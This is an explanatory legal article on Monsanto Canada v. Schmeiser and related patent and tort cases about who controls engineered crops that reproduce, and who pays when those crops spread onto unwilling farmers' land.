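# Monsanto Canada v. Schmeiser and responsibility for engineered things that copy themselves

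## What happened in Schmeiser's fields, and what did the court order?

The Supreme Court of Canada's *Monsanto Canada Inc. v. Schmeiser* (2004) is a patent case about canola, a crop that Canadian farmers grow for edible oil and animal feed. The court held, five to four, that Percy Schmeiser, a farmer near Bruno, Saskatchewan, had infringed a patent held by the agricultural company Monsanto. He had saved and planted seed carrying Monsanto's gene for herbicide resistance without a licence. The court also held that he owed Monsanto no money.

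The law separates two questions that discussions of the case tend to merge. Patent law governs who may control an engineered thing and profit from it. Tort law, which lets an injured person claim compensation for civil wrongs such as negligence and nuisance, governs who must pay when the thing does harm, for instance when an engineered crop grows in the field of a farmer who does not want it. Answering one question does not answer the other, so a company with exclusive rights over a gene may or may not owe its neighbours for damage the gene causes.

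*Schmeiser* decided only the first question. The Supreme Court had to decide whether Schmeiser had infringed Monsanto's patent and, if so, what remedy Monsanto could have. After the trial, Martin Phillipson, a law professor at the University of Saskatchewan, said in The Western Producer's *Monsanto suit more about patents than GM canola* that the wider issues would reach a court only if Schmeiser pursued a countersuit he had threatened, or if another farmer, such as an organic grower, challenged the company.

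### The patent and the licence

A patent gives an inventor a monopoly on an invention for a fixed term in exchange for publishing how it works. Under section 42 of Canada's Patent Act, only the patent's owner may make, construct, use or sell the invention. Anyone else who does so without permission infringes the patent, and not knowing about the patent is generally no defence.

Monsanto's Canadian patent, titled "Glyphosate-Resistant Plants", ran from February 1993 to February 2010. Glyphosate, the active ingredient in Monsanto's herbicide Roundup, kills most plants by blocking an enzyme they need to make an essential amino acid. Monsanto's invention was a gene, assembled from the DNA of different species, that makes a plant's cells produce enough of a similar enzyme to survive the spray. The patent claims covered the gene, the DNA molecules that carry it into a plant, the plant cells that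 contain it, and a method of growing a resistant plant from such a cell. They did not cover the plant itself, which mattered because the Supreme Court had held in 2002 that Canadian law does not allow patents on higher life forms. The judges later split over how far the gene and cell claims reached.

Monsanto licensed seed companies to produce canola with the gene and sold it under the name Roundup Ready. A farmer could spray Roundup over a field after the crop had come up and kill every plant except the canola. About 600 Canadian farmers planted it in 1996, on 50,000 acres. By 2000, about 20,000 farmers were planting it, and they grew nearly 40% of the country's canola.

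Each of these farmers had to attend a meeting about the technology and sign a Technology Use Agreement. In 1998 the fee was $15 per acre planted. The farmer could use the seed for only one crop, had to sell that crop for consumption to a buyer Monsanto had authorised, and could not save seed for replanting or pass it to anyone else. Monsanto could inspect the fields and take samples, which was useful because Roundup Ready canola looks like any other canola and can be identified only by a chemical test or by spraying it with Roundup.

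### From the roadside to nine fields

Schmeiser had farmed for about fifty years and routinely saved part of his canola harvest as seed for the next planting. He testified that he had last bought canola seed in 1993. He also testified, without contradiction, that he had never bought Roundup Ready canola or signed Monsanto's agreement. In 1996, five licensed growers in his municipality planted Roundup Ready canola, one of them on land diagonally adjacent to one of Schmeiser's fields.

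The Federal Court of Appeal's *Monsanto Canada Inc. v. Schmeiser* (2002) gives the fullest timeline of what came next. In late June or early July 1997, Schmeiser and his hired man, Carlyle Moritz, sprayed Roundup by hand around the power poles and in the ditches beside four of his fields as ordinary weed control. Several days later, many canola plants there were still alive. To learn why, Schmeiser made two passes with a machine sprayer along the roadside edge of field 2, covering what he called "a good three acres". About 60% of the canola there survived, in clumps that were thickest near the road and thinned out farther into the field.

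At harvest, Moritz cut field 2 on Schmeiser's instructions. Seed from the sprayed strip went into the box of an old Ford pickup, which sat under a tarp in one of Schmeiser's buildings over the winter.

In 1997 Monsanto's investigator took canola from the public road allowances beside two of Schmeiser's fields, and tests showed that it was Roundup Ready. In March 1998 Monsanto visited Schmeiser and notified him that it believed he had grown its canola without a licence. He nevertheless took the seed from the pickup to a local mill, which treated it for planting, making it unusable for anything else. In spring he sowed it, mixed with untreated seed from his granary, on all or part of his nine fields, 1,030 acres in total. He sold the crop for $142,625.

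The mill had kept samples of the seed, which it later gave to Monsanto without telling Schmeiser. The trial judgment, *Monsanto Canada Inc. and Monsanto Company and Percy Schmeiser and Schmeiser Enterprises* (MacKay, 2001), describes the tests that followed. A tester in Winnipeg ran grow-out tests on the mill's samples, germinating the seed and spraying the seedlings with Roundup, and 95 to 98% of the plants survived. Schmeiser's own lawyer had sent him the first batch. Schmeiser got a lower figure, 63 to 65%, from a portion of the seed that he grew in his yard in 1999, and the Winnipeg tester got a similar result from seed that Schmeiser had forwarded. The trial judge preferred the higher results. He also accepted samples that Monsanto took from the standing crop in July and August 1998 as representative of all nine fields. The spray had killed the ordinary plants in the test strip and the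 survivors supplied the seed, which helps explain why the figure rose from 60% in the strip to more than 95% a year later.

The Supreme Court's account is unreliable on a few of these details. The majority at one point dated the first spraying to 1996, but the trial findings put it in 1997. The majority also traced the seed to field 1, which it described as 370 acres, without mentioning that the sprayed strip lay in field 2. The trial findings place the saved seed in field 2 as well. The 370 acres were Schmeiser's whole canola planting for 1996, spread over four fields.

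### What the trial judge found, and what nobody found

Justice Andrew MacKay's central finding was that in 1998 Schmeiser planted seed saved from field 2 that he "knew or ought to have known" was Roundup tolerant. A farmer who sprays a strip of canola, sees most of it survive and then keeps the seed has every reason to know what he has, whatever he privately believes. Because "ought to have known" was enough, MacKay did not need to decide whether Schmeiser was lying, and he did not. The Western Producer's *Judge didn't rule on Schmeiser's credibility* (2001) reported that he also refused Monsanto the $25,000 it wanted in exemplary damages, which courts award to punish.

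No court settled how the first resistant plants reached Schmeiser's land. The defence suggested several routes, including pollen carried by wind or insects and seed from passing trucks. A neighbour named Borstmayer gave some evidence for the trucks. He testified that a bag of Roundup Ready seed had fallen from his truck and broken open in Bruno in the winter of 1996–97, and that he had then driven the broken bag past Schmeiser's fields. Clumps of resistant plants that thin out with distance from the road would fit seed spilling from a truck. Monsanto's expert, Keith Downey, answered that such high survival rates indicated commercial seed, and MacKay accepted that none of the suggested sources could reasonably explain the concentration of resistant canola in field 2.

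That finding did not establish that Schmeiser obtained the seed dishonestly. Monsanto had at first alleged that he somehow acquired Roundup Ready canola in 1997, but it withdrew that allegation and every other claim about the 1997 crop. The Federal Court of Appeal noted that MacKay had not determined how the plants got there or found that Schmeiser played any part in their arrival. Their origin did not matter to the judges because the infringement lay in what he did with the 1998 crop, after he had run the test strip and received Monsanto's warning.

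Popular accounts of the case leave out most of this. Earth Island Journal's *Percy Schmeiser vs. Monsanto* says that pollen drifted from a field of engineered canola and infected a patch of Schmeiser's crop, and that a lawsuit quickly followed. Greenpeace's *Monsanto wins right to genetic pollution* reported the outcome as a holding that Monsanto could keep polluting farmers' fields. The Supreme Court majority had tried to prevent that reading by stating, in the second paragraph of their reasons, that they were not concerned with "the innocent discovery by farmers of 'blow-by' patented plants on their land". Blow-by plants reach a farm by wind, truck or pollen without the farmer's doing. The campaigners may well be right that Schmeiser's first plants came that way, but they are wrong about the ruling. The court condemned him for isolating the survivors, storing their seed and sowing it across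 a thousand acres.

The appeal judges were more openly uneasy about plants that arrive by accident. They thought it an open question whether Monsanto could get any remedy against a farmer who learned that resistant plants had arrived and merely tolerated them, without saving or planting the seed. After that ruling, Phillipson said of stray canola, "This is not the definitive answer," as quoted in The Western Producer's *Court upholds Monsanto win*.

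Schmeiser's lawyers argued that Monsanto had given up its exclusive rights by releasing into open country a plant it could not contain. MacKay rejected this, pointing to the licence terms, Monsanto's monitoring of growers and its efforts to remove unwanted plants from the fields of farmers who complained. The Federal Court of Appeal agreed, adding that Monsanto had not waived its patent even if complete containment was physically impossible and the company could have taken more precautions. The lawsuit did not address whether Monsanto might owe anyone compensation for failing to contain the gene.

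### Three courts

MacKay ruled for Monsanto on 29 March 2001. He ordered Schmeiser's farming company to pay $19,832. He also ordered delivery up, which takes infringing goods out of the infringer's hands, and granted an injunction for the remaining life of the patent. Three judges of the Federal Court of Appeal unanimously upheld his decision on 4 September 2002 and dismissed Monsanto's cross-appeal for more money.

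The Supreme Court heard the case on 20 January 2004 and gave judgment on 21 May. Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin and Justice Morris Fish wrote for the majority, joined by Justices Major, Binnie and Deschamps. Justice Louise Arbour wrote the partial dissent, joined by Justices Iacobucci, Bastarache and LeBel. The dissenters accepted the patent as valid but would have held that growing the plants did not infringe it. The Court allowed the appeal in part: it upheld the finding of infringement and the injunction, set aside the money award, and ordered each side to pay its own legal costs in every court.

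The injunction barred Schmeiser from planting seed that he knew or ought to have known contained the patented gene or cells. He objected that he could never safely save seed again, because stray resistant canola was now permanently on his land. The appeal judges read the order in his favour, saying that he would not breach it just by being generally aware that such plants turn up everywhere. He would breach it only if he saved and planted seed after spraying or a chemical test had shown him that the plants were resistant, or after he had deliberately avoided finding out.

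### How $19,832 became nothing

A patent owner who wins in Canada can seek damages or an account of profits, but not both. Damages compensate the owner for its loss, while an account of profits takes from the infringer what it earned through the infringement. Monsanto chose an account of profits, and the remaining dispute was over which profits to count.

| Measure | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
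| Monsanto's first position on appeal | $142,625 in sales − $36,690 in costs | $105,935 |
| Profit according to Schmeiser's accounting expert | Before any allowance for his labour | $35,034 |
| Trial award | $35,034 − $15,202 for his labour | $19,832 |
| Unpaid licence fees | 1,030 acres × $15 | $15,450 |
| Supreme Court | Actual profit − profit from ordinary canola | $0 |

MacKay and the appeal judges took the whole profit on the infringing crop and refused to compare it with what Schmeiser would have made on another crop. The Supreme Court held that the law required this comparison. An inventor is entitled only to the part of the profit that the invention caused. Courts calculate that part by subtracting what the infringer would have earned with the best non-infringing alternative from the infringer's actual profit.

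Schmeiser's alternative was to grow ordinary canola. He had sold the 1998 crop for feed, and the buyer paid no premium for a gene useful only to growers. There was also no finding that he had sprayed Roundup on the crop to control weeds, so the gene had not saved him money in the field. His profit was therefore the same as it would have been without the invention, and the award was zero. If the resistance had saved him $10 an acre in weed control, the same method would have produced an award of $10,300.

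Monsanto chose to claim an account of profits instead of damages. Its most obvious loss was the fee that Schmeiser never paid, and the Federal Court of Appeal put the likely ceiling at $15,450. The choice looked sound at trial, where the profits award was $4,382 more than the fees. Three years later it left Monsanto with nothing, because Monsanto could no longer claim damages instead.

The award was zero because of the remedy Monsanto chose and the way Schmeiser grew and sold one crop. Other growers later had to pay. According to The Western Producer's *Monsanto wins Ontario patent cases* (2007), the Federal Court ordered Paul Beneteau, who had knowingly grown 55 acres of Roundup Ready soybeans without paying for the technology, to pay $8,800 in damages, or $160 an acre. Edward Wouters, who had 392 acres, had to pay $107,418.65.

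## Why was growing a plant that copies itself counted as using the invention?

Monsanto's most direct argument was that Schmeiser had made its invention, since every canola plant he raised built new copies of the patented gene and cells. The majority of the Supreme Court of Canada was "not inclined to the view" that he had made the cell, because neither he nor his company had constructed the gene or inserted it into anything. The majority left the point undecided, and the dissenters agreed that he had not made the gene or cell. The case therefore depended on whether he had used the invention. Judges seldom have to interpret "use", because in most patent disputes they can compare what the defendant made or sold with the patent claims.

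### The majority's seven propositions

The majority began with dictionaries, in English for "use" and in French for "exploiter", the verb in the French text of the Patent Act. They then considered the purpose of section 42, its wording and a line of cases going back to 1847. From these they drew seven propositions:

1. Using an invention means utilising it with a view to production or advantage.
2. The basic test is whether the defendant deprived the inventor, wholly or partly, directly or indirectly, of the full enjoyment of the patent monopoly.
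3. Any commercial benefit to be had from the invention belongs to the patent owner.
4. A defendant can infringe by using an unpatented thing that contains a patented one, provided the patented part is significant or important to the defendant's activities.
5. Possessing a patented thing may amount to using its stand-by utility, which is the value of having it available in case of need.
6. Possession, at least in commercial circumstances, raises a presumption of use that the defendant can rebut.
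7. Intention is generally irrelevant, but a defendant who never meant to employ the invention or gain from it may rely on that fact to rebut the presumption.

Monsanto's monopoly entitled it to charge growers a fee, and Schmeiser had grown and sold the crop as a business without paying. The majority thought this clearly deprived Monsanto of part of its monopoly. But the test is less helpful than it looks, because applying it requires knowing how far the monopoly extends. The parties disagreed about whether a patent on a gene and a cell covered a field of plants.

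The majority relied on the fourth proposition, which comes from manufacturing cases, to conclude that growing the plants used the patented cells. In one such case, in 1900, an English court held that an importer infringed a patented process by selling saccharin that someone else had made with it. The majority compared canola cells to Lego blocks: a person who builds a structure from patented blocks without permission can infringe even though only the blocks are patented. It considered canola an even clearer case than a machine with one patented part, because the patented cells made up the whole plant. The majority added that people rarely use patented components in isolation, so a rule protecting only isolated components would give infringers an easy excuse.

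### Why it did not matter whether he sprayed

Schmeiser also argued that he had never taken advantage of the invention, since he had not used Roundup to help grow his crop.

The majority relied on old English cases that treated idle inventions as used. In 1868 a court held that exporters had used patented capsules fitted over the corks of beer bottles while the bottles passed unopened through England, whether or not the capsules had saved any beer. An 1879 case held that a ship's master was using the patented pumps on board, though he had never run them in British waters, because he would have run them if needed. In 1910 Lord Dunedin gave the example of a fire extinguisher, which has "insurance value" even if nobody ever sets it off. The majority treated resistant canola the same way, since a farmer who grows it can spray Roundup whenever weeds become a problem. Whether the invention helped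 the defendant matters only when deciding the remedy, so Schmeiser could infringe the patent and still owe nothing.

The last step in the argument was the presumption of use. A patent owner can rarely prove what a business meant to do with a patented thing, so the business has to show that it neither used the thing nor intended to. In the 1910 case, a boot maker successfully showed this. It owned a machine containing a patented mechanism that was no use in its trade, had put the mechanism aside, and willingly returned it when the patent owner sued. The House of Lords found no infringement.

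Similarly, a farmer could rebut the presumption by proving that the gene's presence on his land was accidental and unwelcome. The majority suggested that he "might perhaps" do this by showing that he acted quickly to have the plants removed and that their concentration was no higher than blow-by canola would produce. Schmeiser could show neither. Nearly all of his crop was resistant, and the majority noted that he never explained why he had isolated the resistant plants and sown their seed.

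These remarks are the closest the judgment comes to a rule for blow-by canola, but farmers should not rely on them too heavily, because the majority worded them tentatively and was not deciding such a case. The majority also did not say what happens to a farmer who learns that some resistant plants have arrived, leaves them alone and goes on saving seed as he always has. He has not selected for resistance, but he has not removed the plants either, and the burden of proof is on him. Justice Arbour thought such a farmer would probably find it difficult to rebut the presumption.

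### Plants that grow by themselves, and the stray bull

Schmeiser's lawyers argued that canola reproduces through the laws of nature, so a farmer does not use the gene when the plants propagate. The majority replied that this ignored what farmers do, from selecting seed to tending the crop until harvest. They wrote that saying Schmeiser's canola had merely "grown itself" denied "the realities of modern agriculture". They also pointed out that many valid patents depend on natural processes. One involved a yeast from domestic sewage that the inventors had adapted to purify waste from pulp mills. The majority based their answer on sowing and cultivation and expressly set aside the "perhaps adventitious arrival" of the first plants, so it does not follow that a farmer uses the gene whenever a resistant plant comes up on his land.

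Schmeiser also argued from the common law of property that he owned the progeny of stray canola, just as a farmer owns the progeny of a stray bull that wanders onto his land. The majority did not dispute that he owned the plants, but held that "[o]wnership is no defence to a breach of the Patent Act." Someone who builds a patented machine from his own steel owns the machine but still needs the patent owner's permission to run it.

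### Justice Arbour's dissent

Justice Arbour began with a precedent that did not exist when the lower courts ruled. In December 2002, three months after Schmeiser lost in the Federal Court of Appeal, the Supreme Court of Canada held in *Harvard College v. Canada (Commissioner of Patents)* (2002), usually called *Harvard Mouse*, that Harvard could not patent a mouse engineered to be prone to cancer. The Court reasoned that higher life forms, including plants, are not "compositions of matter", so they fall outside the Patent Act's definition of an invention. The Patent Office had been willing to grant claims to the engineered DNA and the process, but not to the mouse. Arbour had voted for Harvard in that case, so in *Schmeiser* she was applying a rule she had opposed.

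In her view, the rule meant that Monsanto's claims were either valid but not infringed, because they stopped short of plants, or invalid, because they extended to plants. She chose the narrower reading, under which the claim to the engineered cell ended at the point where the cell begins to multiply and form plant tissue in its laboratory growth medium. Beyond that point, a claim to the cell would be a claim to every cell in the plant, and therefore to the plant. Monsanto had not claimed any plants, and farmers were entitled to rely on the settled rule that an inventor gives up whatever the claims leave out. She wrote that the right test was whether Schmeiser had deprived Monsanto of its monopoly over the invention "as construed in the claims", not whether the company had lost commercial benefits.

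Arbour also rejected the majority's comparisons. A garment maker who puts in a zipper has used one zipper, and a car with patented tyres does not produce more tyres. But canola "can self-replicate and spread", and every cell of every descendant carries the gene without anyone putting it there. Precedents about manufactured parts were therefore a poor guide. Arbour quoted a 2002 warning from the government's Canadian Biotechnology Advisory Committee that a patent on a self-replicating organism covers all its progeny containing the invention until the patent expires. The committee added that much of the organism's value comes from nature rather than the inventor.

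The majority responded that *Harvard Mouse* concerned a claim to a whole animal, while Monsanto claimed only a gene and a cell. Every judge in the earlier case had accepted that a fertilised, engineered mouse egg could be patentable. This is a good answer on whether Monsanto's patent was valid but a weaker one on how far it reached, because a farmer who cannot save, sow or sell a plant without the gene owner's permission is in much the same position as if the plant itself were patented.

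Arbour's solution has a serious practical problem. She said that Monsanto could still stop rival companies from engineering the gene into plant cells, and could forbid its customers by contract to save seed. But a contract binds only the people who sign it, and Schmeiser had signed nothing. On her reading, anyone who came across a few resistant plants could multiply the seed and sell it across the country without infringing Monsanto's patent. She suggested that Monsanto might be entitled only to plant breeders' rights, a separate and weaker form of protection for new plant varieties. Those rights had little history in court. Bosse (2026), in *Recent activity on plant breeders' rights in Canada*, believes that the country's first case on their infringement was decided only in 2026.

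Schmeiser's side had urged the court to protect innocent farmers by making knowledge a condition of infringement, a change that would have affected patents of every kind. Arbour did not adopt it. She thought the law on "use" could not adequately protect bystanders and that Parliament should deal with them expressly. The majority likewise told people worried about biotechnology to take their concerns to Parliament.

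The outcome also depended on which judges heard the case. Three judges sided with the patent owner in both *Harvard Mouse* and *Schmeiser*, and three others sided against the owner both times. Two members of the *Harvard Mouse* majority had retired by 2004, and both of their replacements voted for Monsanto.

### The American route: planting as making

In *Bowman v. Monsanto Co.* (2013), the US Supreme Court also ruled for Monsanto against a farmer who saved seed, but because he had made copies of the invention. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, publishes the unanimous opinion, written by Justice Elena Kagan.

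Vernon Bowman, an Indiana farmer, bought licensed Roundup Ready soybean seed for his first crop each year. For his riskier late-season crop, he bought cheaper soybeans from a grain elevator, which sells them for people and animals to eat. He expected many of them to be resistant to glyphosate, because most local farmers grew Roundup Ready soybeans. He planted them, sprayed the field with the herbicide, and saved seed from the survivors for the next year. He harvested eight crops this way, and the trial court ordered him to pay Monsanto $84,456.

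Bowman's defence was patent exhaustion, the rule that an authorised sale of a patented article ends the owner's control over that article. He argued that local farmers had been allowed to sell their beans to the elevator, so Monsanto could no longer control what a buyer did with them. Kagan agreed that he could eat the beans, resell them or feed them to his animals. But exhaustion applies only to the particular article sold and gives the buyer no right to make another, which is what someone does by planting soybeans and harvesting many more. If exhaustion covered copies, she wrote, the patent monopoly would last for "only one transaction" instead of twenty years.

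Bowman also argued that because soybeans sprout naturally, the beans had made the copies, not him. Kagan found this "blame-the-bean defense" hard to accept, because Bowman had controlled the reproduction by choosing when to plant, killing the plants without the trait and saving seed from the rest.

Two differences help explain why the American court relied on Bowman having made the patented invention, a ground the Canadian majority had avoided. First, US law allows patents on plants and seeds, and one of Monsanto's American patents covered a seed containing the gene, so each harvest produced more of what Monsanto had patented. Second, Bowman had bought his beans in an authorised sale, which gave him a right to use them, so Monsanto had to show that he had done more than use them. Schmeiser had no such right because he had bought nothing.

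Both courts nevertheless based liability on deliberate steps the farmer took, and neither decided whether a farmer would be liable without them. Kagan said her holding did not cover every self-replicating product. The Court left open how exhaustion would apply if copying happened outside the buyer's control, or if it were "a necessary but incidental step" in using the article for something else. She compared the second situation to a rule in US copyright law that lets the owner of a computer program copy it when copying is an essential step in using the program.

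### What later Canadian courts have done with "use"

Patent owners could cite the majority's phrase "with a view to production or advantage" to argue that anyone who profits from an invention is using it. Lenczner Slaght's *Exploring the Boundaries of Patent Protection* (2024), a law firm's note, observes that the prevailing view of "use" after *Schmeiser* was expansive. The Federal Court of Appeal limited that view in *Steelhead LNG (ASLNG) Ltd. v. ARC Resources Ltd* (2024).

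Steelhead owned a patent on a floating plant for liquefying natural gas. A group of gas producers had broken off talks with the company and commissioned their own engineering study for a plant. They showed a summary to potential investors, customers and contractors, and let four of them see the full study. The plant had not been built, but for the purposes of the hearing, the producers accepted that it would have had every essential element of Steelhead's invention if it had been. Steelhead argued that the producers had still used its invention by exploiting its advantages to win business, and it cited *Schmeiser* in support.

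Justice Gerald Heckman replied that *Schmeiser* "says no such thing". Schmeiser had used the patented genes and cells themselves, which were physically in his plants. A defendant has to use the invention described in the claims, and benefiting from its purpose or advantages is not enough. Heckman added that Steelhead's reading would stop competitors from designing a rival plant until the patent expired. If such a plant took ten years to develop, a twenty-year monopoly would in effect last thirty. The ruling stands because the Supreme Court of Canada refused to hear a further appeal in July 2025, according to BLG's *Can one infringe an apparatus patent with mere plans or drawings?*. The ruling makes the majority's test less circular, because a court must first establish from the claims what the monopoly covers. Arbour had insisted on the same starting point, although she read Monsanto's claims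 more narrowly than the majority did.

Two months after *Steelhead*, the Federal Court discussed the limits of stand-by utility in a software case, *AGI Suretrack, LLC v. Farmers Edge Inc* (2024). Two agricultural technology companies disputed a patent on a system for collecting data from farm machinery. Justice Nicholas McHaffie dismissed the infringement claim because the defendant's products lacked elements that the patent required, and he held the whole patent invalid. The Federal Court of Appeal upheld that result in *AGI Suretrack, LLC v. Farmers Edge Inc* (2025). Justice McHaffie's comments on stand-by utility therefore did not decide the case, but they address when keeping a copy of software counts as using it.

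In April 2021 Farmers Edge updated its system so that a device on the farm machine, rather than a server program called Vanessa, processed the data. AGI Suretrack argued that the company was still infringing because it kept an archived copy of Vanessa and could restore it as easily as it had installed the update. McHaffie disagreed, because possessing an unused item is not infringement just because the owner could theoretically use it some day. The updated devices no longer sent data in a form Vanessa could read, so someone would have had to reprogram them first. There was no evidence that Farmers Edge intended to do that or gained anything from having the old code.

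He took a different view of code that could still run. For a time after the update, Vanessa remained on the live server to handle devices that had not yet been updated. Its presence there would have been enough for infringement if the system had otherwise matched the patent claims, whether or not any device sent it data.

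## Who pays when an engineered crop spreads where it is not wanted?

*Schmeiser* did not address what Monsanto might owe a farmer who never wanted its canola. The Western Producer's *A seed developer's responsibility in preventing spread* made this point in June 2004, a month after the judgment. It also raised a question that recurs in the later cases, which is whether the seed company or the neighbour who planted the seed is responsible if stray plants are a nuisance.

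### What a farmer would have to prove

Farmers in Canada, Australia and the United States can bring four main legal claims, all derived from English law. Smyth and Kershen (2006) explain in *Agricultural Biotechnology* how each might apply to engineered crops.

Negligence is carelessness that causes harm. To prove it, the farmer must show that the defendant owed him a duty of care, failed to act as a reasonable person would have, and so caused a foreseeable loss.

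Nuisance is an unreasonable interference with someone's use and enjoyment of their land. A careful defendant can still be liable, but courts ask what ordinary neighbours in the area should tolerate. They also give less protection to unusually sensitive uses of land. Kym (2015), in *Legally Containing the Uncontainable*, disagrees with commentators who put organic farming in that category. Most Canadian provinces also bar nuisance claims against farmers who follow normal agricultural practice, which by 2004 plainly included growing Roundup Ready canola.

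Trespass is direct physical entry onto land by a person or by things under that person's control. The landowner can win without proving damage, but will then receive only a token sum.

The fourth claim comes from *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), in which water from the defendant's new reservoir broke into mine shafts under his land and flooded a neighbour's mine. Under this rule of strict liability, someone who brings a dangerous and unusual thing onto his land must pay for the harm it does if it escapes, even if he was careful and meant no harm.

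A farmer who sues for negligence also faces the problem that courts usually refuse compensation for pure economic loss, meaning lost money that does not result from injury to the claimant's own person or property. They refuse it because one careless act can reduce the income of everyone in a market. If a neighbour's weedkiller drifts over a fence and kills an organic crop, the lost sale follows from physical damage, and the farmer can usually recover it. If European buyers stop ordering organic canola from Saskatchewan because they distrust the whole province's crop, the farmer may lose just as much without anything touching his plants, but he usually cannot recover that loss. Cross-pollination is hard to classify because the plant is alive and edible, but the farmer may be unable to sell it as what he meant to grow.

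### Hoffman v. Monsanto: release is not escape

In 2002 Larry Hoffman and Dale Beaudoin, two organic grain farmers in Saskatchewan, applied to bring a class action against Monsanto Canada and Bayer CropScience. Bayer sold Liberty Link canola, which tolerates a herbicide other than Roundup. The federal government had approved both companies' canola for "unconfined release", which allowed farmers to plant it in open fields. According to The Western Producer, the two men hoped to represent 950 organic farmers in a claim they valued at $14 million.

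The farmers first alleged that stray engineered canola had caused organic growers to lose their certification, but they dropped this claim because they could not show that anyone had lost it. Canadian certifiers treated "organic" as a description of how a crop was farmed and did not penalise accidental traces. The farmers instead sought compensation because they had lost the European market for organic canola, could no longer practically grow canola, and had to pay to remove engineered plants they had not sown.

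On 11 May 2005, Justice Gene-Ann Smith refused to let the class action go ahead. At that stage she had to decide whether the facts the farmers alleged could support a claim in law, so she held no trial and made no finding about how far the canola had spread.

According to Smyth and Kershen, the judge rejected the negligence claim for three reasons. The farmers had not alleged facts showing that the companies should have foreseen the market's reaction. They also had not alleged physical damage or a relationship with the companies close enough to create a duty of care. Even if they had overcome both problems, they were claiming pure economic loss, which raised the threat of "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

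The nuisance claim failed because the farmers' allegations did not show that the companies had substantially caused the interference. The farmers had not alleged that the canola was harmful in itself, that it made organic canola unfit to eat, or that the companies had broken the rules for its release. The trespass claim failed because the entry was not direct. The companies had sold seed to growers, whose crops later shed pollen and seed that reached other people's land.

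Under *Rylands v. Fletcher*, Smith held that the companies could be liable only if something had escaped from property they owned or controlled. She did not think anyone could reasonably argue that the commercial release of an approved crop was such an escape. The reservoir owner in *Rylands* had wanted to keep his water in, but Monsanto and Bayer sold their seed for farmers to plant across the Prairies, and any pollen that spread came from plants in those customers' fields.

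Under this reasoning, a company that let a few engineered plants spread from its own test plot might face strict liability, while a company that sold the same seed to thousands of farmers would not. The distinction is odd but defensible, because a regulator has considered the deliberate release and nobody has considered the accident. However, a claimant against the seller must then argue that the decision to release the seed was careless, and in *Hoffman* the rule on pure economic loss was an obstacle to that argument.

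The farmers did better with Saskatchewan's environmental statutes. An older Act made whoever owned or controlled a pollutant liable for its discharge, and Smith held that the companies neither owned nor controlled the canola by the time it spread. "At best, the action would lie against farmers who cultivate GM canola," she wrote. The Act that replaced it in 2002 covered any "substance" and defined its other terms so broadly that she called the potential liability "staggering". She accepted that organic farmers had an arguable claim under the new Act for clean-up costs incurred after it took effect. She also allowed a claim that the companies had needed the province's approval under a separate law on environmental assessment. But each farmer would have to bring these claims alone, and the cost of clearing one farm would rarely justify a lawsuit.

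The Saskatchewan Court of Appeal upheld her decision on 2 May 2007, calling the case "replete with weakness in every respect", as quoted in SeedQuest's *Court of Appeal for Saskatchewan dismisses class action certification application* (2007). The Supreme Court of Canada refused to hear a further appeal that December. The following April, The Western Producer's *Sask. organic farmers drop GM canola lawsuits* (2008) reported that Hoffman and Beaudoin would not sue individually, so the surviving claims never reached trial.

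### Marsh v. Baxter: suing the neighbour

Smith's remark suggested that the defendant could instead be a farmer who cultivates the canola, and an Australian couple sued one. Steve and Susan Marsh grew grain and raised sheep on their certified organic farm at Kojonup in Western Australia. In 2010, the first year the state allowed farmers to grow engineered canola, their neighbour Michael Baxter planted some. He harvested it by swathing, which means cutting the crop and leaving it in rows to dry. Wind carried cut plants and seed pods onto the Marshes' land, and their certifier, NASAA, withdrew its approval from about 70% of the farm. Both sides agreed that this cost the Marshes A$85,000.

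Unlike Hoffman and Beaudoin, the couple had a known source, plant material on their own land and an actual loss of certification, but they still lost. Justice Kenneth Martin ruled in 2014 that Baxter had grown a lawful crop and was not responsible for NASAA's decision. FoodLegal's *Landmark GM judgment points finger at organic certifying body* reports that he found the decertification resulted from NASAA's "erroneous application" of its own standards. The canola had not harmed the sheep and could not cross with anything the Marshes grew, so he treated their loss as purely economic. In *Breaking New Ground*, Bunn and Douglas (2024) regard the judgment as notable for narrowly limiting when claimants can recover such losses.

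The state's Court of Appeal upheld the result by two to one on 3 September 2015, according to Lederman and Mainland (2015) in *Organic farmer loses WA Court appeal against GMO crop neighbour*. The majority did not think that a farmer deciding whether to swathe his crop or harvest it standing had to consider whether a certifier might penalise his neighbour. They also did not think the Marshes could restrict what Baxter grew by signing up to a standard with no tolerance for engineered material. President Carmel McLure dissented and would have held Baxter liable in nuisance. According to the law firm Russell Kennedy, the High Court of Australia refused to hear a further appeal. Martin had ordered the Marshes to pay about A$804,000 of Baxter's legal costs, more than nine times what they had lost.

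Because the certifier made a mistake, *Marsh* is a weak guide to cases in which stray material does disqualify a crop. Even so, farmers had failed against the developers in Canada and against the grower in Australia.

### Three American cases in which the developer paid

American farmers have won far larger sums than either group asked for. All three of the best-known cases ended in settlements.

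| Crop and developer | Approval when it spread | What went wrong | Settlement (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarLink corn, Aventis | US approval for animal feed and ethanol, but not human food | It mixed with corn meant for food | $100 million plus interest (2003) |
| LibertyLink rice, Bayer | None for the variety that spread | Traces turned up in the US long-grain rice supply | Up to $750 million (2011) |
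| Viptera corn, Syngenta | Full US approval, but none in China | China rejected US shipments | $1.51 billion (2018) |

The first lawsuits were over StarLink corn, which farmers brought after it turned up in the food supply. In 2002 a federal judge in Illinois allowed negligence and nuisance claims by farmers whose crops or stored grain StarLink had physically contaminated. Their corn could no longer legally be sold as food, so it counted as damaged property, and the rule on pure economic loss did not bar their claims. The judge excluded farmers whose corn was mixed with StarLink only after they had sold it. Smyth and Kershen note that one commentator put the eventual settlement at $110 million.

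Another group of farmers lost on the same distinction in *Sample v. Monsanto* (2003). They grew conventional corn and soybeans and sued over markets lost to approved engineered varieties, but they had dropped their claim that the engineered crops had contaminated their own. The judge dismissed the case because their loss was purely economic.

Bayer's rice followed the same pattern as StarLink. The variety, LLRICE601, had been field-tested but never sold when traces of it turned up in commercial rice in 2006. Japan and the European Union restricted imports, and the price of American rice fell. US regulators approved the variety about three months later, too late to help farmers with rice to sell. Bayer lost a series of trials before it agreed to the settlement, which covered about 11,000 growers.

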